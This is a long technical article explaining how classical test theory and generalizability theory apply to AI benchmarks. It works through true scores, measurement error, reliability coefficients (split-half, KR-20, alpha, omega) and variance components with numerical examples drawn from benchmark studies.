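# Classical test theory applied to AI benchmarks: reliability coefficients and the standard error of measurement

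## What does classical test theory say about a test score?

Classical test theory is a body of statistics that divides a test score into a stable part and an error. Psychologists developed it during the twentieth century for mental tests and school examinations, mainly to find out how consistently a test tells people apart. AI developers face a similar question about benchmarks, the sets of scored questions and tasks on which they compare language models. The theory applies to measurements of any collection of objects, as Traub points out in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, so the test-takers can be language models.

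The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast AI agents operate a computer, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of desktop-computer tasks. Only the random seed differed between runs, while the prompt and step limit stayed the same. The scores averaged 90.82%, with a standard deviation of 1.79 points. Someone who ran the test once could easily have reported 89% or 92%.

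### The true score and the error

Let X be the observed score, the number that one run of the test produces. The basic equation of the theory is

X = T + E

where T is the true score and E is the error. Brennan (2021) calls the equation deceptively simple, because nobody observes either term on the right. On its own it is empty, since any number is the sum of two unknown numbers. The definition of T gives it content. Imagine testing the same model over and over under equivalent conditions, with no run affecting the next. T is the average of X over all those repetitions, in other words its expected value, and E is the difference X − T in any one run.

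*Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* (van der Ark, Emons and colleagues, 2026) calls the distribution of one test-taker's possible scores a propensity distribution. It need not be bell-shaped, and its width can differ between test-takers. If repetitions differ only in their seed, 90.82% is an estimate of Astra's true score on those 50 tasks, and a run that scored 92% would have an error of about +1.2 points.

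For people, the repetitions are a thought experiment, because a person remembers the questions and gets tired. A language model can start afresh each time, but someone still has to decide what may vary between repetitions, such as the seed, the prompt wording, or perhaps the questions themselves. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, stress that no choice is right for every purpose, and a different choice changes both T and E.

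Two properties of the error follow from the definition alone. First, for any one model, the average of E is the average of X minus T, which is T − T = 0. Second, the error is uncorrelated with the true score across a group of models. Each model's T is a constant and its errors average zero, so the product T × E averages zero for each model and therefore for the whole group. Hence Cov(T, E) = 0. The same argument works for the error on one test and the true score on another. The definition allows errors to be larger for some models than for others. For example, the score of a model close to 100% has little room to vary.

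Errors on two different tests, however, could rise and fall together even though each set averages zero. In *Part II*, an article on the most common reliability coefficient, Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) obtain uncorrelated errors only by adding the assumption that, for each test-taker, the scores on the two tests are independent. This assumption can fail, for example when a person is ill while taking both tests. Traub recounts that Charles Spearman, the psychologist whose work began the theory, considered this case and replied that the investigator should design a better experiment. For a benchmark, the equivalent might be an overloaded server that cuts long answers short on the day both tests run.

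Borsboom (2005), in *True scores*, quotes the psychologist Philip Levy: "Nothing, not even real data, can contradict classical test theory". This is a fair description of the theory's definition of a true score, but less so of its assumption about errors, which has consequences that researchers can check. William Brown, a contemporary of Spearman, compared covariances that should be equal if errors were independent, and in 1913 claimed to have shown that they were not.

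### Reliability

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance. Since Cov(T, E) = 0, the variance of observed scores across a group of models splits cleanly:

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

Suppose four models have true scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and that on every run a coin toss adds 5 points to a model's score or takes 5 away. The true scores have a variance of 125 and the errors a variance of 25. The eight equally likely observed scores are 55, 65, 65, 75, 75, 85, 85 and 95, and their variance is 150.

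Reliability is the true share of this variance:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

In the example, the reliability is 125/150, or 0.83. Because Var(T) depends on which models are in the group, reliability depends on both the test and the group of models. The standard error of measurement is a separate quantity that gives the typical size of the error in points, here 5.

Nobody can compute reliability straight from this definition, because T is unobservable. The classical way round the difficulty is a second test. Two tests are parallel forms if they give each model the same true score and have equal error variances, and if their errors are uncorrelated. Call the scores X = T + E and X′ = T + E′. Then

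Cov(X, X′) = Var(T) + Cov(T, E′) + Cov(E, T) + Cov(E, E′) = Var(T)

The two middle terms vanish by definition and the last one by assumption. Both forms have the same variance, so dividing by the two standard deviations amounts to dividing by Var(X):

Corr(X, X′) = Var(T) / Var(X) = reliability

Reliability is therefore the correlation between parallel forms. It is also the squared correlation between observed and true scores. The covariance of X with T is Var(T), again because the error drops out, which gives

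Corr(X, T)² = Var(T)² / (Var(X) × Var(T)) = Var(T) / Var(X)

In the example, observed scores correlate 0.83 with scores on a parallel form and 0.91 with the true scores. The second correlation is higher because only one of its two variables contains error. Lee and Harris note that the correlation between parallel forms is the only one of these expressions that contains only observable quantities. Using it to estimate reliability therefore depends on the assumption that errors on the two forms are uncorrelated. If a single coin toss set a model's error on both forms, the forms would give identical scores and correlate perfectly, but every score would still be 5 points away from the true one and the actual reliability would still be 0.83.

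### Parallel, tau-equivalent and congeneric measures

People usually do not know whether two tests are parallel. Two tests yield three observable numbers, two variances and a covariance. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Personality Project, counts ten unknown variances and covariances behind them. Assuming the tests are parallel removes enough unknowns to solve for reliability, but the two tests alone cannot confirm that assumption. Psychometricians have therefore defined weaker relations between tests. The table applies them to the four models above, whose true scores on form A are 60, 70, 80 and 90.

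| Relation between the forms | True scores on form B | Error variances |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 60, 70, 80, 90 | Equal |
| Tau-equivalent | 60, 70, 80, 90 | May differ |
| Essentially tau-equivalent | 56, 66, 76, 86 | May differ |
| Congeneric | 50, 55, 60, 65 | May differ |

The Greek letter tau stands for the true score. Tau-equivalent forms give each model the same true score, but one form may be noisier, for instance because its grader is less consistent. With essentially tau-equivalent forms, one may also be harder by the same amount for every model, here 4 points. Congeneric forms need only have true scores that lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. In the last row, each 10-point gap between models shrinks to 5 on form B, so form B separates the models less well, though it ranks them in the same order.

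Weaker assumptions require more tests. Three tau-equivalent tests are enough to estimate the reliability of each. With four tests, an analyst only has to assume that they are congeneric, and can check that assumption against the data.

### The table of models and questions

Benchmark developers rarely have four versions of a test, or even two. What they usually have is a table with one row for each of N models and one column for each of n questions. For questions with a right answer, a cell contains 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Here is a very small one:

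| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share correct | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | |

Each column is a one-question test with its own true scores and errors. If the question stays fixed across repetitions, a model's true score on it is the probability that the model answers correctly. A single 0 or 1 is weak evidence of that probability, so the useful information is in how the columns vary together.

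The four scores have a variance of 2. A column's variance is the share correct times the share incorrect, and over the five columns these variances add up to 0.875. (Q1 contributes nothing, because every model got it right.) The remaining 1.125 comes from covariances between columns. If errors on different questions are uncorrelated, the covariance between two columns equals the covariance between their true scores:

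Cov(X₁, X₂) = Cov(T₁, T₂)

So the 1.125 counts as true-score variance, ignoring chance variation from having only four models, while the 0.875 combines true-score and error variance in unknown proportions. Coefficient alpha and the other measures of internal consistency estimate how much of the 0.875 is true-score variance.

Any such coefficient describes the table as a whole. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which each row is a written response, each column is a criterion, and each cell is a verdict from a language model acting as judge. KR-20, an internal-consistency coefficient, was 0.5223 for the verdicts of the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.5231 for verdicts free of scoring error. Because a perfect judge would get almost the same figure, it would be a mistake to read 0.52 as the judge's reliability.

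### Where the theory came from

The idea of a true score is older than classical test theory. Borsboom traces it to an 1888 lecture in which Francis Edgeworth proposed treating the average verdict of competent critics on an essay as the true verdict, and departures from that average as errors. Astronomers and physicists already treated their observations this way.

The theory proper begins with Spearman (1904), *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*. Spearman noticed that repeated measurements of the same mental ability do not correlate perfectly, and inferred that error must also weaken the correlation between different abilities. He corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Karl Pearson had found a correlation of about 0.5 between brothers for both mental and physical traits, and Spearman's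 correction raised the mental figure to 0.8. Pearson objected angrily that the formula could produce correlations above 1. Spearman attributed such results to sampling error.

The correction requires a reliability, and in 1910 Spearman and Brown independently published a way to estimate it from the two halves of a single test. Brown (1910) includes a table of "reliability coefficients", in which tests with a reliability of 0.60 reach 0.75 when two are combined. But a test can be halved in many ways, 126 for only ten questions, and each gives a somewhat different estimate. In 1937 Frederic Kuder and Marion Richardson replaced the halves with a formula, KR-20, that uses every question at once but applies only when answers are marked right or wrong. Louis Guttman extended it to other kinds of scoring in 1945, and Lee Cronbach made it famous in 1951 as coefficient alpha. Frederic Lord and Melvin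 Novick set out the whole theory in a 1968 textbook, and their definition of the true score as an expected value is still used today.

### Reliability and validity

A test is valid for a purpose if its scores support the conclusions that people draw from them, for example that a model with a high score on a reasoning benchmark is good at reasoning. A test can be reliable without being valid. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is perfectly consistent. Reliability statistics don't reveal such a fault because the true score, T, is defined as an average over repetitions, so anything that affects the score in the same way every time is part of T and not of the error, E. If some models have seen a benchmark's questions during training, they will do well on them every time. The chapter warns that a benchmark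 with an alpha of 0.95 may be a reliable measure of this contamination.

Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2025) emphasise in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* that the theory also allows each question to measure a different attribute. Sijtsma and Pfadt give the example of adding up a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The sum is meaningless but highly reliable, because all three barely change when measured again.

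Low reliability, on the other hand, does limit validity. Let Y be some outcome that the test ought to predict, and assume that the test's error is unrelated to it. Then Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, Y), and it follows that

Corr(X, Y) = Corr(T, Y) × √reliability

The first factor on the right cannot exceed 1, so a test's observed correlation with an outcome cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on psychological research on language models, gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40. Its correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome cannot exceed about 0.63.

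There is good reason to examine reliability before validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a validity study of 56 benchmarks, excluded those that ranked models unreliably. Studies of psychological tests for language models still rarely check both properties, according to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025). That study checked both for tests of sexism, racism and morality, and judged validity by whether a model's test score matched its behaviour in realistic tasks.

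## What is a language model's true score, and what counts as error?

A model's true score depends on what the tester allows to vary between repetitions. Suppose two laboratories repeatedly test the same model on the same questions, but one keeps the prompt fixed while the other rewords it each time. They are estimating different true scores, because the effect of wording counts as error only for the second laboratory.

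### Repetitions for people and for models

Lord and Novick used a story from Paul Lazarsfeld to picture independent repetitions for a human test-taker, as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002) describe in *Functional Thought Experiments*. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks again. The brainwashing makes his answers independent of each other. They vary because he is unsure, and his true score is the proportion of favourable answers over many rounds.

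An evaluator can do this to a language model by opening a new conversation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the noise from generating different answers to the same question prediction noise. Wang notes that researchers usually cannot measure its equivalent in the physical world, where doctors, for example, cannot undo a treatment and try it again. Repeated attempts are not independent, however, if an agent finds files left over from its previous attempt.

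### What may change between repetitions

The table lists things that a tester might allow to change, and the true score that results. A tester can also combine several rows.

| What may change | The true score |
|---|---|
| Sampled answers | The model's expected score on these exact questions, with this prompt, judge and software |
| Questions | Its expected score over the domain that the questions stand for |
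| Prompt wording | Its expected score over all acceptable wordings |
| Judge | Its expected score over all acceptable judges |
| Software that runs the model | Its expected score over all acceptable installations |
| Training seed | The expected score of the models that one training recipe would produce |

Which variations in a test are acceptable depends on the test's purpose. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Asking a model to reason step by step instead of answering at once breaks this rule because it may change what the test measures. For agents, the paper counts a change of harness (the software that supplies the system prompt, tools and agent loop) as a change of prompt.

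The same reasoning applies to judges. If a benchmark's rules specify one judge model, that judge's leniency is part of every true score, but if any competent judge is acceptable, differences in leniency are error. Software can affect scores even when the tester turns off random sampling. Messing cites measurements in which the computing infrastructure still caused accuracy to vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. In the last row of the table, the object of measurement is the training method instead of a single model, because a company choosing between two methods wants to know about the methods and not the one model that each happened to produce.

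Some ways of reducing noise also change the true score. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero the model always picks the most probable next one. Suppose a model whose sampling is otherwise unrestricted answers two questions that each need one word. It gets the first right 60% of the time and the second, which has only one possible wrong answer, right 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. This removes the noise but moves the true scores from 0.6 and 0.4 to 1 and 0. A majority vote over three answers would move them to about 0.65 and 0.35. Wang notes that among the common remedies only averaging and fixing the random seed leave the mean unchanged. Messing accordingly treats temperature as something like a dose, which the tester chooses and reports.

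### These questions or questions like them

Evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without saying whether it concerns the questions in the benchmark or a wider domain. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, give the two targets separate names. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their work as NIST AI 800-3. Let p be the probability that a model answers a particular question correctly. Then

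benchmark accuracy = average of p over the n questions in the benchmark

generalized accuracy = average of p over all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark

Suppose a model answers exactly half the questions in a domain correctly and always gives the same answer to each. A developer draws 100 of these questions at random, and the model answers 52 correctly. Its score of 52% has no error as a measure of benchmark accuracy, but is 2 points too high as a measure of generalized accuracy. Only testing the model on new questions would reveal this error, because every run on the original set gives the same score. Scores on random sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points.

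Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the questions matter in themselves. Wang's examples are a driving test whose questions are published in advance, and specific open problems such as P versus NP. Benchmark accuracy would also suit a developer checking whether a software update has changed a model's answers. Generalized accuracy is the better target for most claims, because they cover more than the benchmark's own questions. Someone who says that a model is good at programming, for example, does not mean only the 164 problems in HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark.

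One objection to generalized accuracy is that nobody drew the questions at random from a domain. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, argues that benchmark developers seem to assume, usually without saying so, that their questions are exhaustive or representative. But a quality such as mathematical reasoning can appear in infinitely many situations, so no set of questions can be proved to represent all of it. I think this objection limits generalized accuracy but doesn't make it useless.

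Keller and colleagues define a model's true score over questions similar to those in the benchmark, so a high true score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, supports the prediction that the model will do well on more questions of that kind. Whether it also shows skill at scientific research is a question of validity.

The error bars depend on whether the target is benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks. *New Report*, NIST's announcement, explains that the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of questions. It adds that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too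 wide for benchmark accuracy. It is 5 points for the model that always scores 52%. Keller and colleagues get narrower intervals for generalized accuracy from a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability, but this requires more assumptions about the data.

### The variance components of a benchmark

When several models answer the same questions, an analyst can divide each result into an overall average and four effects:

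result = average + M + Q + MQ + R

M is the model effect, how much better or worse a model does than other models across the whole domain. Q is the question effect, which is positive for easy questions. MQ is the interaction, a model's particular strength or weakness on one question, perhaps because it memorised the answer. R is the residual, the difference between the model's score of 0 or 1 on a question and its probability of success on that question. The variances of these effects are the variance components.

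The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook estimates them from mean squares, which measure how far averages lie from each other. The four models that scored 5, 3, 3 and 1 on five questions had an overall average of 0.6. The shares of correct answers on each question were 1.00, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.50.

- For models, the squared distances of the four averages (1.0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2) from 0.6 add up to 0.32. Multiplying by 5 questions and dividing by 3, one less than the number of models, gives 0.533.
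- For questions, the squared distances add up to 0.325. Multiplying by 4 models and dividing by 4, one less than the number of questions, gives 0.325.
- The squared distances of all 20 cells from 0.6 add up to 4.8. Models account for 1.6 of this and questions for 1.3. Dividing the remaining 1.9 by 3 × 4 gives 0.158.

The last figure estimates Var(MQ) + Var(R). The mean square for models contains the same quantity plus five times Var(M), and the one for questions contains it plus four times Var(Q). Subtracting gives

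Var(M) = (0.533 − 0.158) / 5 = 0.075

Var(Q) = (0.325 − 0.158) / 4 = 0.042

Four models are far too few for trustworthy estimates, but the arithmetic is the same for a large table.

Var(MQ) and Var(R) can't be estimated separately because each cell contains only one answer. If a weak model gets a hard question right, it may know that particular answer or it may have been lucky, and the cell contains a 1 either way. Collecting several answers per cell helps distinguish the two cases, because a model that knows the answer will be right again, while one that was lucky will often be wrong. The variation of answers within cells therefore estimates Var(R) alone, and the analyst can then work out Var(MQ).

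For generalized accuracy, the analyst often doesn't need to separate the interaction from the residual, since both are error. For benchmark accuracy the analyst does, because a model's strengths on these exact questions are part of its true score. In the example, one run can't show how much of the 0.158 is interaction and how much is residual. If it is all interaction, a second run would reproduce the table exactly and the reliability for these five questions would be 1. If it is all residual, the reliability would be 0.70.

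Two tasks with similar average scores can differ in how much of their error comes from the choice of questions and how much from variation between runs. NIST reports that a set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Results on individual questions were more consistent across runs for "Penguins in a Table", but success varied more from question to question. Its scores would therefore change more than those for "Formal Fallacies" with a new set of questions, but less in a rerun with the same questions.

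### Relative and absolute error

A model's score on n questions is the average of its results, so it contains the average of the n question effects. Every model that answers the same questions gets the same amount from this source. If the questions happen to be easy, all scores go up together and the differences between models stay the same. Hence there are two error variances:

relative error variance = [Var(MQ) + Var(R)] / n

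absolute error variance = [Var(Q) + Var(MQ) + Var(R)] / n

Relative error matters for a leaderboard on which all models answer the same questions. Absolute error matters for a claim about a model's level of performance, such as "this model solves 80% of problems of this kind", and for comparisons across different question sets. Wang gives the example of one test-taker who scores 50% on this year's exam and another who scored 60% on last year's. The second may have scored higher only because last year's questions were easier.

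Each error variance has its own coefficient. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives both in their usual form: the variance of the thing measured, divided by that variance plus the relative error variance (written Eρ²) or plus the absolute error variance (written Φ). For the four models the results are:

| | Relative error only | Absolute error |
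|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Five questions | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Coefficient alpha for this table is 0.70, the same as the relative coefficient for five questions. Alpha measures how consistently the whole test separates models that all take it. It leaves out Var(Q) because adding the same amount to every model's result on a question doesn't change the differences between models. The Stanford AIMS Lab's coefficient for a single response divides Var(M) by the sum of all four components, which gives 0.27. This is the share of the variation in results that is due to the choice of model when the model and question are both picked at random. The two figures differ mainly because one is for a single question and the other for five, and only partly because of Var(Q). The textbook uses "generalizability coefficient" both for this single-response figure and for a later formula that leaves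 out Var(Q).

On real benchmarks, Var(Q) can be large. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the estimated average accuracy, and interactions between questions and models for 10.5%. The interactions' share would be larger for a single model, because averaging over several models dilutes them. Even so, much of the uncertainty about the level of accuracy on MMLU comes from differences between questions, which cancel when we compare models on the same questions.

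### Several sources of error at once

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963, extends this method to any number of sources, or facets, such as prompts, judges and occasions. A generalizability study estimates the variance components. A decision study then uses them to predict the error of another design, such as one with fewer questions and more judges.

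The analyst first has to decide what the test is measuring. On a benchmark, the developer wants to find differences between models. In the depression study, language models rate patients, so differences between patients are the object of measurement and disagreement between models is a source of error. That study combined patients, models, prompt templates, formats and views, which gives 31 variance components. It had one observation per combination, so it could not separate the interaction of all five from the residual.

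The analyst also has to decide whether each facet is random or fixed. A facet is random if its conditions stand for others the tester might have used, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. *AI Cartography* (2026) considers ranking models by their average over six benchmarks and counts every interaction with the benchmark as error, because these interactions change a model's rank from one benchmark to the next. An analyst who cared only about those six benchmarks would count the interactions as part of the true score.

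*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) shows how much can depend on this decision. The study tested models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds (the software around a model) and treated both benchmarks and scaffolds as random facets. Interactions between models and benchmarks accounted for about 59% of the random variance, and the generalizability coefficient was only 0.25. Treating the benchmarks as fixed would have moved those interactions into the true score and raised the coefficient. However, the analysis included only five models, and the coefficient's 95% interval ran from 0.00 to 0.88, so the study provides little evidence about whether the reliability is low or high.

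### Which models do the tested models represent?

That interval came from resampling the five models as if they were a random sample from some population. Messing instead treats models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately and do not want to generalise to a population of models. Both approaches are legitimate, but only the first supports conclusions about untested models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its questionnaire scores correlated at 0.965 or higher across runs, which shows that the same 25 models answer consistently, but not whether the results would hold for new ones.

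Large samples of models exist. Ilić and Gignac (2023) used 591 language models and 12 tests, after removing redundant models from a leaderboard of 3,862. But many models on public leaderboards are further-trained or merged versions of a few base models, and related models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models from one leaderboard and found more agreement on wrong answers between models with the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. In a second dataset, two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) predicted the benchmark performance of variants of a common base model. Predictions that combined family relationships with patterns of past results had a correlation of 0.72 with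 actual performance. Averaging the results of a model's relatives achieved 0.37, so a model's family only partly predicts its performance.

How strongly the errors of related models correlate again depends on what may change between repetitions. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined five variants of a small Qwen model on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across all questions, the correlation between two variants' right and wrong answers was typically about 0.90. For the average of the two benchmark scores, the correlation was only 0.46 if individual questions could change. GSM8K has far fewer questions than MMLU, so it contributes 91% of the sampling variance of that average, and the variants resembled each other less on it. If whole MMLU subjects could change instead of single questions, the correlation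 was 0.92.

Because of these resemblances, relative error differs between pairs of models. Strengths that two related models share on particular questions cancel in a comparison between them. The number of rows in a table of models and questions also exaggerates the amount of evidence. If each of the four example models appeared ten times, alpha would stay at 0.70, but a calculation that treated the 40 rows as independent would give a much narrower interval around it. If only the best model appeared ten times, alpha would rise to 0.82 with no change to the test.

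Publicly released models are also a selected group. Yang and Chen cite evidence that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one platform before a release and published the best. An analyst who wants to generalise to future base models should therefore resample whole families instead of single variants, and say which models could have entered the table. This selection does not affect the true score of a single model, which is defined only by repetitions of the test on that model.

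## How is internal consistency calculated from a table of models and questions?

Measures of internal consistency estimate reliability from a single run of a benchmark. The example here has six models and five questions:

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
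| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share correct (p) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | |
| Variance, p(1 − p) | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.222 | |

The question variances add up to 1.00. The scores average 3, and their variance is (4 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 6 = 1.667.

### Split-half reliability

The oldest method divides the questions into two halves, scores each half separately and correlates the two sets of scores across models. That correlation, r, is the reliability of a test half as long, so it needs a correction. If the halves are parallel forms with variance v, the true scores on each half have variance rv. The whole test has variance 2v + 2rv. Each model's true score doubles, which multiplies the true-score variance by four. Hence

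reliability of the whole test = 4rv / (2v + 2rv) = 2r / (1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula for a test of double length. Five questions don't divide evenly, so here are the three ways to split the first four:

| Halves | Correlation | Spearman–Brown | 4 × Cov / Var(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 + Q2 and Q3 + Q4 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Q1 + Q3 and Q2 + Q4 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Q1 + Q4 and Q2 + Q3 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

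The first split puts both easy questions in one half. That half's scores have a variance of only 0.22, compared with 0.67 for the other half, so the halves are clearly not parallel. The last column is four times the covariance between the halves, divided by the variance of the four-question score. This formula allows unequal variances, but the result still depends heavily on the split.

With more data, researchers can average over many random splits. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) did this by splitting repeated trials instead of questions. It measured how much irrelevant text in the prompt changed a model's success rate on each question, using 20 trials with the text and 20 without. It then split the trials into random halves and correlated the two sets of changes across questions. The correlation averaged 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 0.50 on HLE, a set of very difficult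 questions. The lowest correlation for any of the eight models on MMLU-Pro was 0.60, which the Spearman–Brown formula raises to 0.75.

### KR-20 and coefficient alpha

KR-20 needs no split:

KR-20 = n / (n − 1) × [1 − Σp(1 − p) / Var(X)]

For the six models and five questions, this gives 5/4 × (1 − 1.00 / 1.667) = 0.50.

Coefficient alpha uses the same formula but replaces p(1 − p) with the ordinary variance of each question's scores, so it also works for questions that allow partial credit. For right-or-wrong questions, the two coefficients are identical as long as the analyst calculates every variance the same way. Many programs divide by N − 1 to compute a variance, which would make the score variance 2.0. Using that variance with p(1 − p) would give a coefficient of 0.63 instead of 0.50.

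The score variance of 1.667 is the sum of 0.667 from covariances between questions and 1.00 from the questions' own variances. The 0.667 counts as true-score variance, as before, and so does an unknown part of the 1.00. Alpha estimates that part on the assumption that each question's true-score variance equals the average covariance between two questions. There are 20 ordered pairs of questions, so that average is 0.667 / 20 = 0.033, and the five questions contribute 5 × 0.033 = 0.167. The estimated true-score variance is 0.667 + 0.167 = 0.833, which is half of the score variance.

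Alpha also removes the need to choose a split. For the first four questions, alpha is 0.67, exactly the average of the last column in the table of splits. Alpha equals the corresponding average for any test with an even number of questions.

When all questions have the same variance, alpha depends only on their number and their average correlation, r̄:

alpha = n × r̄ / [1 + (n − 1) × r̄]

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, the correct verdicts on ten criteria had an average correlation of only 0.098. From this, the formula gives 0.52, close to the actual KR-20. Benchmarks with many more questions can have high coefficients even if individual questions correlate weakly. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* and found an average KR-20 of 0.95 to 0.97 in each of four groups of subjects. The models ranged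 from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and this variety itself raises the coefficient.

### When is alpha a lower bound?

Alpha cannot exceed the reliability as long as errors on different questions are uncorrelated. To see why, take the true scores T₁ and T₂ on two questions. The variance of their difference cannot be negative, so

Var(T₁) + Var(T₂) ≥ 2 × Cov(T₁, T₂)

Summing this inequality over all pairs of questions shows that the average true-score variance of a question is at least as large as the average covariance between questions. Alpha uses the average covariance in place of that variance, so it can underestimate reliability but not overestimate it.

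The two are equal if the questions are essentially tau-equivalent, but right-or-wrong questions of different difficulty can hardly satisfy this condition. The probability of success on a hard question might rise from 0.1 for a weak model to 0.8 for a strong one, but on an easy question only from 0.9 to 1.

Psychometricians disagree about when alpha is useful. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* accepts alpha as an estimate of reliability only if the questions measure one thing, are essentially tau-equivalent and have uncorrelated errors. Sijtsma and colleagues reply that alpha equals the reliability under these conditions, but is still useful as a lower bound without them. They are right for someone who wants to know whether a benchmark is reliable enough, because a lower bound of 0.95 shows that it is. A low alpha is much less informative, because the reliability could be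 higher. *Rejoinder*, a paper on the future of reliability, points out that an alpha of 0.9 puts the reliability between 0.9 and 1, and that classical test theory alone cannot narrow that range.

The size of the gap between alpha and reliability depends on whether we measure benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. If each of the six models always repeated its own answers, the reliability of benchmark accuracy on these five questions would be 1, but alpha would still be 0.50. For generalized accuracy, with questions drawn at random from a domain, alpha is an ordinary estimate of how reliably a test of this length compares models across that domain.

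All of this assumes that errors are uncorrelated across questions. If they are correlated, for example because several questions refer to the same passage, alpha can exceed the reliability. Alpha can also be too high by chance when it is calculated from a few models.

### Coefficient omega

Omega drops the assumption that every question reflects ability equally strongly. It starts from a model with one common factor:

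score on question j = νⱼ + λⱼ × θ + εⱼ

Here θ is the ability of the AI model, scaled to have a variance of 1, and νⱼ is the average score on the question. The loading λⱼ is the amount by which the expected score rises when ability rises by one standard deviation. The last term, εⱼ, is whatever ability does not explain, and its variance is ψⱼ. Adding up the questions gives a true part of (Σλ) × θ, with variance (Σλ)². If the εⱼ are uncorrelated, their variances simply add, so

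omega = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σψ]

Suppose four questions have loadings of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each has a total variance of 0.25. The loadings sum to 1, and the unexplained variances are 0.09, 0.16, 0.21 and 0.24, which sum to 0.70. Omega is 1 / 1.70 = 0.59. Alpha for the same questions is 4/3 × (1 − 1 / 1.70) = 0.55. With four equal loadings of 0.25, omega and alpha would both be 0.57.

The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook recommends omega for AI benchmarks because often only a few questions still separate the strongest models, which makes alpha underestimate reliability. The underestimate is small on a long test. With 25 copies of each of the four questions, omega would be 0.973 and alpha 0.971. *A tutorial on Bayesian single-test reliability analysis with JASP* also describes the difference as usually small when a test measures one thing, and adds that omega is trustworthy only if the one-factor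 model fits the data.

Omega is also harder to estimate, since the analyst has to fit a loading for every question. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports omega for only three of its five scales, because the other two had too many questions for the procedure. Omega closely matched alpha on the three scales.

### Why a high alpha does not show that a test measures one thing

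Alpha can be high even when a benchmark measures two unrelated abilities. Suppose a benchmark has 100 mathematics questions and 100 translation questions, all with the same variance. Any two questions on the same subject correlate at 0.3, while mathematics and translation questions do not correlate at all. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.149, so alpha is 0.97, yet two models with the same total could have opposite strengths. If the benchmark were split by subject, the correlation between the two halves would be zero. Alpha stays high because it averages over all possible splits, and nearly all of them mix the subjects.

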